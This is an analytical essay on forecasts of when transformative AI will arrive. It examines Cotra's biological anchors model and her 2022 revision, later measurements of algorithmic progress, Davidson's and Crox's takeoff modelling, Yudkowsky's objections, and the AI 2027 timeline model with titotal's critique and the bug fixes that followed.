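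Cotra had seen little evidence since her earlier forecast that meta-learning would take less computation to train than she had thought. Some people had cited EfficientZero, a system that learned to play video games from a couple of hours of experience per game. Cotra wasn't convinced that this was comparable to human learning, because the system spent those hours learning facts such as which way the paddle moves, which a person picks up within a minute. But she had become less sure that the first transformative systems would need meta-learning at all. She now thought that models that learned inefficiently might be enough to automate AI research. They could train on an enormous amount of existing code, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and experimenting that led to it.

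For a single anchor, cutting the horizon from three hours to one second divides the computation needed by about 10,000. That is a little over 13 halvings, or about 12 years at the exchange rate above. The effect on the whole forecast is much smaller, because Cotra had already given weight to short horizons in 2020 and kept some weight on long ones in 2022. The change belongs with the redefined milestone, since she made it because she had changed the kind of AI she was describing.

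### A new anchor and a feedback loop

Two of the reasons changed the structure of Cotra's model. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed a horizon between one second and 1,000 seconds, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The average on that logarithmic scale is about 32 seconds, far above the one second of an ordinary language model. In 2022 she gave significant weight to a separate anchor called "GPT-N", after OpenAI's language models. It represents the possibility that developers could get TAI by scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain, with some further training that needs far less data.

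Training with a one-second horizon takes about 1/32 of the computation, or five halvings, which shortens the forecast by about four and a half years for anyone who fully accepts the new anchor. Cotra said she had thought of the possibility before but had found it less salient. GPT-3, which made it vivid, came out in June 2020, about a month before she finished most of her work on the report.

The other structural change concerned investment. Cotra had originally forecast hardware, algorithms and spending by extrapolating past trends. By 2022 she thought a better model would relate the rate of progress to the money and effort put into research. If AI products made money before TAI arrived, companies would invest more in chips and algorithms, and both would improve faster than the old trends. Early AI systems might also do some of the research, adding more effort than hiring could. Tom Davidson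 was working out the details at the time, in research that led to his Full Takeoff Model.

None of Cotra's seven reasons was simply a higher assumed rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter who had heard that recent data suggested a halving time of one year asked whether she was still using about two and a half years. The feedback argument implies faster progress in future, but that depends on future investment and doesn't change the estimate of the existing trend.

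### What had happened since 2020

Only two of Cotra's reasons rest mainly on events. One is that deep learning had continued to improve as developers scaled it up. Her model already assumed an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually produce a transformative model, so two years of expected progress was weak new evidence. She described the effect on her confidence as modest.

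A rough calculation supports her conclusion. Suppose that, if scaling were going to fail, there was a 25% chance of the failure showing by 2022. Seeing no failure then raises the 80% to about 84%. With everything else unchanged, a 35% chance of TAI by some date becomes at most about 37%. This is the most straightforward case of new data changing a parameter, but it is also one of the least important.

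The other piece of evidence was that AI systems had improved on some benchmarks notably faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra was unsure how much weight to give this and said it might deserve more. It had no obvious place in her model, which started from the brain and made few predictions about what AI could do in the next year or two. She compared the problem to working out how good a mouse would be at coding if someone had bred mice for it over thousands of years. New data prompted the change, but the benchmark results could not be used to set any of the model's inputs, so she made the change by judgement on top of the model.

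A commenter who looked more closely at the evidence found that most of the surprise came from two of the four benchmarks compared, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects). Developers had set the records on both with fairly simple techniques and a great deal of computation. That fits Cotra's emphasis on computation well, but it doesn't support her argument that automating human researchers would greatly speed things up.

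### Computation per dollar

The last reason on Cotra's list is the only one she expressed as a number. She had put the computation that a dollar bought in 2020 at 10^17 operations, and she now thought this was nearly ten times too low. Hadshar quotes her three corrections:

- She had based the estimate on Nvidia's V100 chip, which dated from 2018. Its successor, the A100, delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar.
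- She had used the public rental price of about $1 an hour, but big companies pay two to three times less.
- She had assumed that a training run uses about a third of a chip's theoretical capacity. Developers had since raised this to perhaps a half.

The midpoints of the ranges give a correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. That is 3.2 doublings, or about eight years of Cotra's hardware trend at one doubling every 2.5 years. By her later reckoning, her 2020 figure for computation per dollar was right for about 2012. After two more doublings, the corrected 2020 value matches the 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar that Hadshar lists as Cotra's revised estimate for 2025.

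The correction is equivalent to eight years of hardware progress, but spending and algorithms also improve in the model, so the three together make up the same factor in less time. At the combined rate, the correction brings TAI forward by a little under three years, or about four once spending has reached its cap. That is still a substantial part of a ten-year revision, considering that Cotra put the correction at the bottom of her list.

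Most of this change corrects mistakes. Big companies already got better prices in 2020. The A100 is less clear, since Cotra later recalled that it came out almost immediately after her report. But the report mentions the chip. A technical adviser had told her that it was substantially more powerful than the V100, and she used this as evidence about the rate of improvement without changing the starting point. Together, the better prices and the A100 account for a factor of 6.25, or about six and a half of the eight years. Better use of chips accounts for the other year and a half. Using a third of a chip's capacity was normal when she wrote, so this part reflects later progress, even though she included it in the figure for 2020.

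### Reasons for later dates

Cotra also gave reasons for a later date, which she considered a lot weaker overall. One was a 2022 result from DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla. Her report had assumed that the data needed for training grows with model size to the power 0.8. The Chinchilla result indicated that data should grow in direct proportion to size for the most efficient use of computation. A model a thousand times larger than the starting point would then need 1,000 times as much data, rather than about 250 times. That quadruples the data requirement and delays the date by nearly two years, enough to cancel more than half of the correction for computation per dollar.

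Commenters found it hard to accept that the Chinchilla finding should make TAI later. The researchers had discovered how to reach a given level of performance with less compute, and developers could still use the old method. The finding delays TAI in Cotra's model because the model sets the AI system's size by comparison with the brain and then works out how much data the system needs. If one fixes the level of performance instead, the same finding brings TAI forward. One critic concluded that no one should trust the biological comparison enough to let it reverse the obvious implication of a better training method. That is a fair objection to the model, but Cotra was applying the model consistently.

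Slow commercial progress was another reason. She was somewhat surprised that companies hadn't done more with language models commercially by August 2022, and she took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they looked or harder to turn into useful products. Asked what she had expected, she mentioned assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. A commenter suggested that large companies were holding products back for fear of a public relations disaster, in which case the lack of products is weaker evidence about the technology.

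According to Hadshar, Cotra had also come to think a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely than she had forecast. This affects the forecast's early years most, because the model starts all later growth in spending from that run.

She also did not adopt the whole outlook of people with short timelines. She still thought that training TAI would probably be very expensive, with only about a 15% chance of it costing less than $10 billion. She gave a similar chance that it would come from a company with less than 2% of the value of the largest technology companies.

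### How much was rethinking

| Reason, in Cotra's order | Cause of change | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough | Redefined milestone | Rethinking |
| Meta-learning may be unnecessary | Redefined milestone | Rethinking |
| GPT-N anchor | Model structure | Rethinking |
| Feedback from investment | Model structure | Rethinking |
| Deep learning kept scaling | New data for a parameter | Events |
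| Fast progress on benchmarks | Judgement on top of the model | Events |
| Computation per dollar too low | Corrected mistake | Mostly rethinking |

Cotra did not say how many years each reason was worth, but she ranked them by importance. If no reason outweighs one above it, scaling and benchmarks together account for at most a third of the movement towards earlier dates. They reach a third only if the first six reasons are equally important and the seventh counts for nothing. If the whole hardware correction also counts as an event, the limit rises to three sevenths. These limits are approximate because she called the order rough, but rethinking clearly accounts for more than half.

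The two columns of causes are less distinct than they look in the table. Coding models improved between 2020 and 2022, and seeing them work may have helped Cotra imagine AI automating AI research. But her acknowledgements suggest that conversations influenced her more directly. She thanked the researcher Carl Shulman in connection with three of the first four reasons, and named Kokotajlo among the people who helped her picture what training with short horizons could look like.

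## What later data showed about the biological anchors model

Cotra's 2022 revision moved her median in the direction that later evidence supports, but that alone doesn't show that she had found the fault in her model. A forecaster can improve a date by changing the wrong part of the model, and the faulty part will then distort every later forecast built on it. By 2025, enough data existed to check her growth assumptions, and the worst was one she had not changed in 2022.

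Later data can be used to check only half of the biological anchors model, its forecast of growth in effective compute. The amount of effective compute that transformative AI requires will stay uncertain at least until such a system exists.

### Assumed and measured growth

Scott Alexander published the best-known comparison of the model's forecasts with later data in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. By his account, Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. He attributed most of the gap to algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% they had expected. Their estimates of companies' spending and the price of computation were close, but they ignored the increasing length of training runs.

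Alexander drew on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Crox took his measurements from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. His figures differ from Alexander's.

| Yearly growth factor | Alexander, assumed | Alexander, measured | Crox, assumed | Crox, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
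| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 | 21.6 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 11.1 |

The 2.8 and the 1.9 follow from the rows below them, and the last row follows from the effective compute row. Alexander's figures are easy to misread because 3.6 appears twice with different meanings.

The two men nearly agree on what happened but disagree on what the models had assumed, perhaps partly because they are averaging over different periods. Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute would grow more than sixfold a year until 2025, while spending doubled every six months, and then only about 2.3-fold a year. The average is about 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2032, but closer to Crox's 2.5 over the longer run.

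The choice affects how much of the error to attribute to the algorithmic assumption. On a logarithmic scale, that assumption accounts for about three quarters of the gap in Alexander's figures but only about half in Crox's, because Davidson's model also had physical computation growing too slowly. Cotra did better on physical computation in the short term. She had forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, and Crox cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

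The last row shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and Alexander describes AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude away, a factor of 10^12. At the assumed rate of 3.6-fold a year, covering that distance takes log(10^12)/log(3.6), or 21.6 years, which leads from 2020 to the early 2040s. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold, it takes 11.7 years, which leads to the early 2030s. Six years of growth covers just over half the distance at the measured rate, compared with little more than a quarter at the assumed rate.

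### Where the slow rate came from

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, and Alexander quotes her description of it. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched the score of AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency improvement of 68% a year.

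Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Grace's 2013 survey of six domains, most of them outside machine learning. She didn't examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who knew the results, told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened the 16-month halving time, partly because she thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She warned that this step left a great deal of room for judgement, that many readers would want to change her numbers, and that some would reasonably prefer a faster rate than her sources gave.

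Her adjustment made the forecast worse, but it was the smaller part of the error. Threefold growth a year means a halving every seven and a half months, about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown had found. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between her rate and the measured one, and the rest was already in her source. In the calculation above, using the 16-month figure unchanged would have cut the 21.6 years to 18. Changing only the algorithmic rate to the measured one would have cut them to 13.

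Alexander says the study was so far off because algorithmic progress looks up to ten times slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, than on hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests a related reason. Most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The tested innovations that help equally at every size added up to less than a tenfold gain. A study of small classifiers would therefore miss much of the efficiency gain in large language models.

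The same finding is a reason for caution about the replacement figure of threefold yearly improvement. If the gains depend on scale, some of that improvement is a by-product of companies training bigger models, and it would shrink if growth in computation slowed. Crox also noted that some measured gains come from tuning that works for one family of models but not the next. In his conservative scenario, he cut algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year. Even at that rate, combined with the measured growth in physical computation, the twelve orders of magnitude take about 16 years. A correction would therefore still be needed, though it could be considerably smaller than Alexander's.

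### What the 2022 revision left alone

Cotra did not replace the algorithmic trend in her 2022 changes, although she described all three of her growth forecasts in the post as simple trendlines that she "didn't put very much thought into".

The reader who asked whether Cotra still assumed a halving time of about two and a half years had heard the one-year figure from Jaime Sevilla, who researches trends in AI. Another commenter pointed out that Hernandez and Brown's paper also reported faster halving for some transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and for some systems trained by trial and error. This commenter still had some sympathy for Cotra's caution. A one-year halving time would have cut the 21.6 years to about 16, a larger change than most of those in the post.

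The revision therefore improved the date but did not correct the growth rate. Using the measured rate would have moved the date earlier still. It would also have changed how far her other corrections moved the date, because each halving of the requirement saves less time when effective compute grows faster. With threefold algorithmic progress, the correction for computation per dollar would have moved the date by about 16 months instead of nearly three years.

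### Davidson's model and its recalculation

In 2023 Tom Davidson added the kind of feedback that Cotra had proposed. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. In his model, AI does a growing share of the work between those two points, including the research that improves chips and algorithms, and investment jumps once AI can do about 6% of economic tasks. Davidson expected the step from 20% to 100% of jobs to take about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

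According to Alexander, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox gives the model's original date as 2040, perhaps because he ran it once with Davidson's best guesses instead of taking the median of many runs. Davidson's model was much more elaborate, but it kept the same weak estimate of algorithmic progress, about 30% a year, for the period before the feedback takes hold.

Crox made two changes to the model and reported the effect of each, but Alexander's review gives the impression that Epoch's growth figures alone move the model's forecast to 2030.

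| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Measured growth | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The model has no simple setting for algorithmic progress. It assumes that each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so to get threefold progress, Crox had to make research input grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

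Crox based his estimate of the compute requirement on the AI systems of late 2024. He guessed that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and he estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 operations. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Working up from 2.5%, Crox got a requirement of 2 × 10^32 operations instead of Davidson's 10^36.

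The first change rests on measurements, while the second rests on a percentage that Crox admitted was hard to ground in evidence, and he called the second change the more debatable. If the true share in 2024 was 0.25% or 15%, the date would move substantially. The "around 2030" in his summary is about the average of three further scenarios, which assume different growth rates and requirements. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 2026, the central one in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one in the mid-2030s. The aggressive scenario has already failed, since AI will not be doing every economic task by the end of this month.

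Measured growth alone accounts for a little over half of the move from 2040 to 2030. A reader who takes 2030 as the old model's forecast with correct data is also accepting Crox's guess about what AI could do in 2024.

Crox expected growth in training computation to slow to about threefold a year by 2027, and to 2.5-fold by 2030, as costs reached hundreds of billions of dollars. More recent figures are mixed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Individual companies can outgrow the total only temporarily, by taking a larger share of it.

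### Too few parameters, held too firmly

Some critics had already seen this weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model rested essentially on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford even an extremely wasteful route to AI, and the details of the anchors hardly matter. He mentioned the thin basis for the algorithmic forecast almost as an aside, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

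Alexander seems right that Nostalgebraist picked the wrong parameter but correctly saw that one or two numbers controlled the result. The price of computation fell about as Cotra expected, and the assumption in the aside caused the most error. Nostalgebraist deserves credit for naming that assumption, but his doubts gave readers no reason to expect an earlier date rather than a later one.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data to draw on and correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for quantities such as the halving times instead of distributions that change over time.

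For example, suppose the requirement is fixed at twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If algorithmic progress is also fixed, at 1.3-fold a year, the model reaches AGI in 2041 and gives no chance of an earlier date. If the forecaster instead gives a 20% chance that the true rate is threefold, the model gives a 20% chance of AGI by about 2033, even though the forecaster's best guess about algorithms hasn't changed. Cotra's actual model had a wide distribution for the requirement, so it gave early dates some probability, but Alexander notes that it gave less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

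Distributions would have helped only if they were wide enough. The fastest halving time in the evidence Cotra cited was 13 months, or about 1.9-fold a year, so a range drawn from those sources would have left out the threefold rate. To include it, she would have needed to give weight to the faster results for transformers or allow for all her sources being misleading in the same direction.

The superforecasters whose growth estimates pushed the forecast from Cotra's model to about 2090 were even more sceptical when asked directly. Hadshar reports that their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

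### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He thought estimates of how much brains or evolution compute have no useful connection to when people will build AI. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Alexander compares this to aircraft, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would look hard for better ones and probably find them before then.

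Yudkowsky's essay opens with an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Moravec's date was for the computing power strong AI would need, so the essay's first example of a failed biological forecast is weaker than it looks.

A 2026 reply to Alexander, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, makes a fuller case for Yudkowsky. Multiplying rough guesses can work well if each is roughly right. When five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the product, and averaging it with other estimates only hides the problem. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computation comes from nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an AI.

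Alexander argues in the model's defence that the extreme anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that needs training on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the date. The reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of helpful aliens. Those also cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

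The comparison is a good reason to distrust Cotra's distribution of requirements, but it does less to explain why her date was too late. The data exposed an error in an ordinary extrapolation from a published study, and that error would have made the date just as late in a model with no biology in it. With measured growth and the old requirement, the calculation gives dates in the early to mid-2030s, which many forecasters would now find reasonable. Alexander allows that the anchors may have produced a sensible estimate by luck, and nobody can yet rule that out.

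The two sides also disagree about whether the new method Yudkowsky described has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved their systems by letting them use more computation to reason before answering. According to the reply, GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, the extra reasoning explains much of the recent speed of progress and is just what Yudkowsky was describing. Alexander thinks the trend has changed, but only modestly. One commenter on the reply took his side, arguing that the extra reasoning soon costs more than hiring people and so can't replace growth in training.

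Crox did not try to model the new reasoning methods in depth, and the growth rate he took from Epoch was already about five times what Davidson had assumed. The model was therefore too slow before reasoning systems could have made much difference. If those systems do count as a new method, they are a reason for early dates in addition to the faulty growth rate.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, and he said so when many people thought Cotra's date was aggressive. The evidence for his reasons is mixed. The methods of 2020 have so far scaled much as Cotra expected, but faster. However, the recalculation that gives 2030 does so partly by dropping the biological requirement and working up from what AI can already do. This somewhat supports his view that the anchors were never the useful part.

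### The argument over Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky has since directed his criticism at Open Philanthropy more than at Cotra. He thinks the foundation sponsored and cited an analysis that was obviously wrong at the time, and that his detailed rebuttal had almost no effect on the foundation. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* also says the report probably made policy worse among the funders and researchers who relied on it. A commenter there added that any bureaucracy can commission a long report with graphs and equations, and that its conclusion will tend not to shock the bureaucracy.

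The foundation's defenders replied that the report never claimed much confidence, and that 2050 was a move in the right direction for the many readers who had expected AI even later. They also thought it odd to call an organisation hopeless when its researcher had brought her date forward by ten years within two years.

Neither side has shown how much the date affected the foundation's grants. The best evidence comes from Cotra, who wrote in 2022 that her new timeline should in theory shift money towards AI risk, but that it made no practical difference because the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find and evaluate good grants for. That suggests the late date did little harm to the budget. It might still have affected which projects looked worthwhile, or how urgently staff tried to recruit people, which is where Cotra expected her own behaviour to change most.

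Kokotajlo defended the model differently, saying it had been useful to him. He went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each parameter to a value he thought more accurate, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, the forecasters must be starting from an intuition and choosing numbers to fit. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but said working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

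Yudkowsky's complaint is fair against anyone who cites the model's date as independent evidence. It is weaker against Kokotajlo, who used the model to turn a disagreement about dates into disagreements about particular numbers. Some of those numbers, including the rate of algorithmic progress, could be checked against later data.

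## Why the AI 2027 authors moved to later dates in 2025

Cotra's model gave late dates mainly because she expected algorithms to improve slowly. The AI 2027 authors erred in the other direction by assuming that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the coding. When they corrected this and other parts of their model during 2025, its dates moved several years later, and most of that shift had little to do with what happened in AI that year.

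### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler of the two methods in the April 2025 model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the level required for a superhuman coder (SC). It starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project had to judge how long a horizon an SC would need and how fast horizons would grow.

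Lifland put the required horizon at ten years of working time, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He set it this high partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were not the very best engineers and didn't know the code. Jurkovic's figure was a month and a half. Both used 4.5 months as the horizon's doubling time, a compromise between the 7 months METR had found for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this pace would hold, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

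If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
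| 40 | 137 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 45 |

If the count starts in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite at the start of 2029. Any fixed percentage reduction eventually makes the horizon infinite. With a 1% reduction, this takes 450 months.

Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes a little over 16 doublings. That is 73 months at a constant pace, or 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. He added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released. With the faster doublings, that puts SC about 40 months away.

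Those are months at the 2024 pace of progress, but the model assumes that AI increasingly helps with the research. Lifland estimated that AI made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that SC would make it 8.5 times as fast, with the multiplier rising in between. According to the AI Futures Project, the model with median parameters then gives January 2027 for SC, 21 months after publication. The assumed help from AI roughly halves the wait. It also roughly halves the wait with constant doublings, bringing SC forward to September 2028, so progress speeds up in calendar time even in the version that the authors called exponential.

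### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland trusted the other method more. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, choosing its ceiling themselves, and the curve reached the best human scores in 2026. Lifland then used his own, much wider range for that date, from September 2025 to January 2031.

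From that point he allowed about 18 months for AI to become able to handle month-long projects with clear instructions and automatic tests. He added another 24.5 months for closing the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without clear instructions. These are again months at the 2024 pace, and the model shortens them with the same research multiplier.

The shape of the time-horizon curve matters less here, because the curve only has to reach tasks that take about a month. But nobody could measure most of the gaps, and a mistake in the research multiplier affects both methods.

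### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland at first doubted it would move the team's overall median significantly, then decided it might. The AI Futures Project gave its full answer in December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal objected first to the shape of the curve. "Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, and countless curves fit that description. titotal fitted two of them to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed with this part of the critique and liked it. They also admitted that they hadn't spent much time considering other functions.

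They withdrew one of their arguments that doubling times were shrinking. They had noted that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after finishing them, and took this as a sign that the trend was bending upwards. But a shrinking delay means that progress was slower than the release dates suggest. If two models came out 24 months apart, the first seven months after it was finished and the second only one month after, then they were finished 30 months apart.

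The authors defended the faster-than-exponential curve and concluded that the 45% probability they had given it was too low. They define a task's length as the time a person needs to do it, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that moving from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which carry over from one long task to another, while moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks depends more on specialised knowledge.

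titotal found neither argument convincing. A person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount, so an infinite horizon is a very strong claim, and AI developers have far fewer examples of long projects to train on than of short ones.

The authors' argument supports an upward bend at some point before AI surpasses people at everything, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial only for tasks lasting weeks to months. His estimates of the difficulty of successive doublings, which he made without checking what they implied, corresponded to a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. By his judgement, then, a constant 10% reduction is too large for short tasks and too small for long ones.

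#### Starting values and past data

The 45-month figure depends on the length of the first doubling and the size of the reduction, but not on the starting horizon. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

The authors answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how fast the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. Suppose AI in April 2025 had managed only 28-second tasks, five doublings short of 15 minutes. The first doubling should then take 4.5 / 0.9^5, or 7.6 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 76 months instead of 45.

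That makes the curve coherent, though users of the published model had to know to change both numbers. It also leaves the date dependent on the size of the reduction, for which the authors had little evidence. A 5% reduction would have doubled the 45 months to 90.

titotal's most damaging test was to run the model backwards. It gave a research multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools had made research much slower than having no AI at all. Jurkovic himself thought that they had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

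The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the multiplier. Lifland had intended to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, halfway to SC. The code interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The model attributes half of AI progress to computation, which the multiplier doesn't affect, so progress at the halfway point was about twice the 2024 pace when it should have been 1.4 times.

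With the bug fixed, the multiplier matched the authors' estimates for past years reasonably well. The curve with shrinking doubling times also fitted METR's older data much better, while the one with a constant doubling time fitted worse. The authors called the improvement largely luck, because they had not checked the model against past years before publishing. They don't want to rely heavily on past fit, since METR's trend has few data points and combines three different sets of tasks. That caution is reasonable for the time-horizon data, but the check needed no new information and would have exposed the bug in April.

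#### The graph and the presentation

The AI 2027 website showed METR's data with a curve reaching superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. The curve had not come from the model, and Lifland had meant to replace it with a model run but ran out of time. titotal objected that Alexander and Kokotajlo had nonetheless cited new AI results that landed near the curve as support for their forecast.

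The authors apologised. They had since found another bug, which applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon. In their defence, they pointed out that the drawn curve was higher during 2025 than the model's typical path to SC in March 2027, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if compared with the real path. They are probably right about the direction, but matching a curve that the model hadn't produced didn't test the model.

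titotal also noticed that the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench never entered the simulation, which used the forecasters' own date ranges. The authors defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but they basically agreed that the RE-Bench part served no purpose. They blamed a lack of time for its survival and left it out of their next model.

More broadly, titotal thought that the graphs, appendices and code made guesswork look rigorous, and that people shouldn't make life decisions based on such a model. The authors replied that many decisions depend on a view of timelines, stated or not. Someone who starts law school without considering AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away. This is a good argument for making a rough forecast, but it doesn't address the complaint about presentation. The authors partly conceded that complaint by adding a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially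 on intuitive judgement.

### What the fixes did to the dates

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly because of suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the SC median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which moved the first method's forecast 13 months later and the second's 8 months later. Suppose a company's total research effort to date doubles every year, and each doubling improves its software by the same factor. If AI permanently doubles the researchers' productivity, total effort eventually becomes twice what it would have been, so the company gains one extra doubling, or one year of progress in total. In the April model, the company would have gained an extra year of progress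 every year.

Lifland also let doubling times start shrinking later in some simulations, with the start more likely at longer horizons. This moved the time-horizon method's forecast five months later.

Fixing titotal's bug added another nine months and brought that method's median to November 2029. In total, the fixes moved the median 27 months later and cut the chance of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It maintained that 30% is still a substantial chance, and it is, but the model's odds had gone from slightly in favour of SC by that date to more than two to one against.

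### How each author's median moved

The authors' own forecasts for AGI moved in steps, which the AI Futures Project later listed with their reasons.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo made his largest revision in August, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's view of timelines and agreed with its direction but not its exact numbers. In November he moved his forecast to "around 2030", saying that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 story.

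By the end of December he was relying mostly on the new model. It clashed with his intuition that automated coding (AC) was no more than five years away, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions.

He thought time horizons had most likely grown faster since 2024 because companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. They couldn't keep expanding it at that rate once it took up most of their training computation, so he expected a slowdown within a year or two. He mentioned private information that pointed the other way, and said he expected to move his dates somewhat earlier in his next update.

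Lifland attributed his July move to the corrections to the model and to "downlift". He didn't explain the word, but it presumably refers to a METR study from that month in which experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they used AI. The AI Futures Project cites the study for its finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If AI was helping less than its users believed, the multiplier for early 2025 was probably too high as well. Lifland didn't say how much each reason contributed to the two-year move.

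In November he moved to 2035 because of early results from the new model. The apparent return to January 2035 probably reflects greater precision, since the group counts "2035" with no month as the middle of the year.

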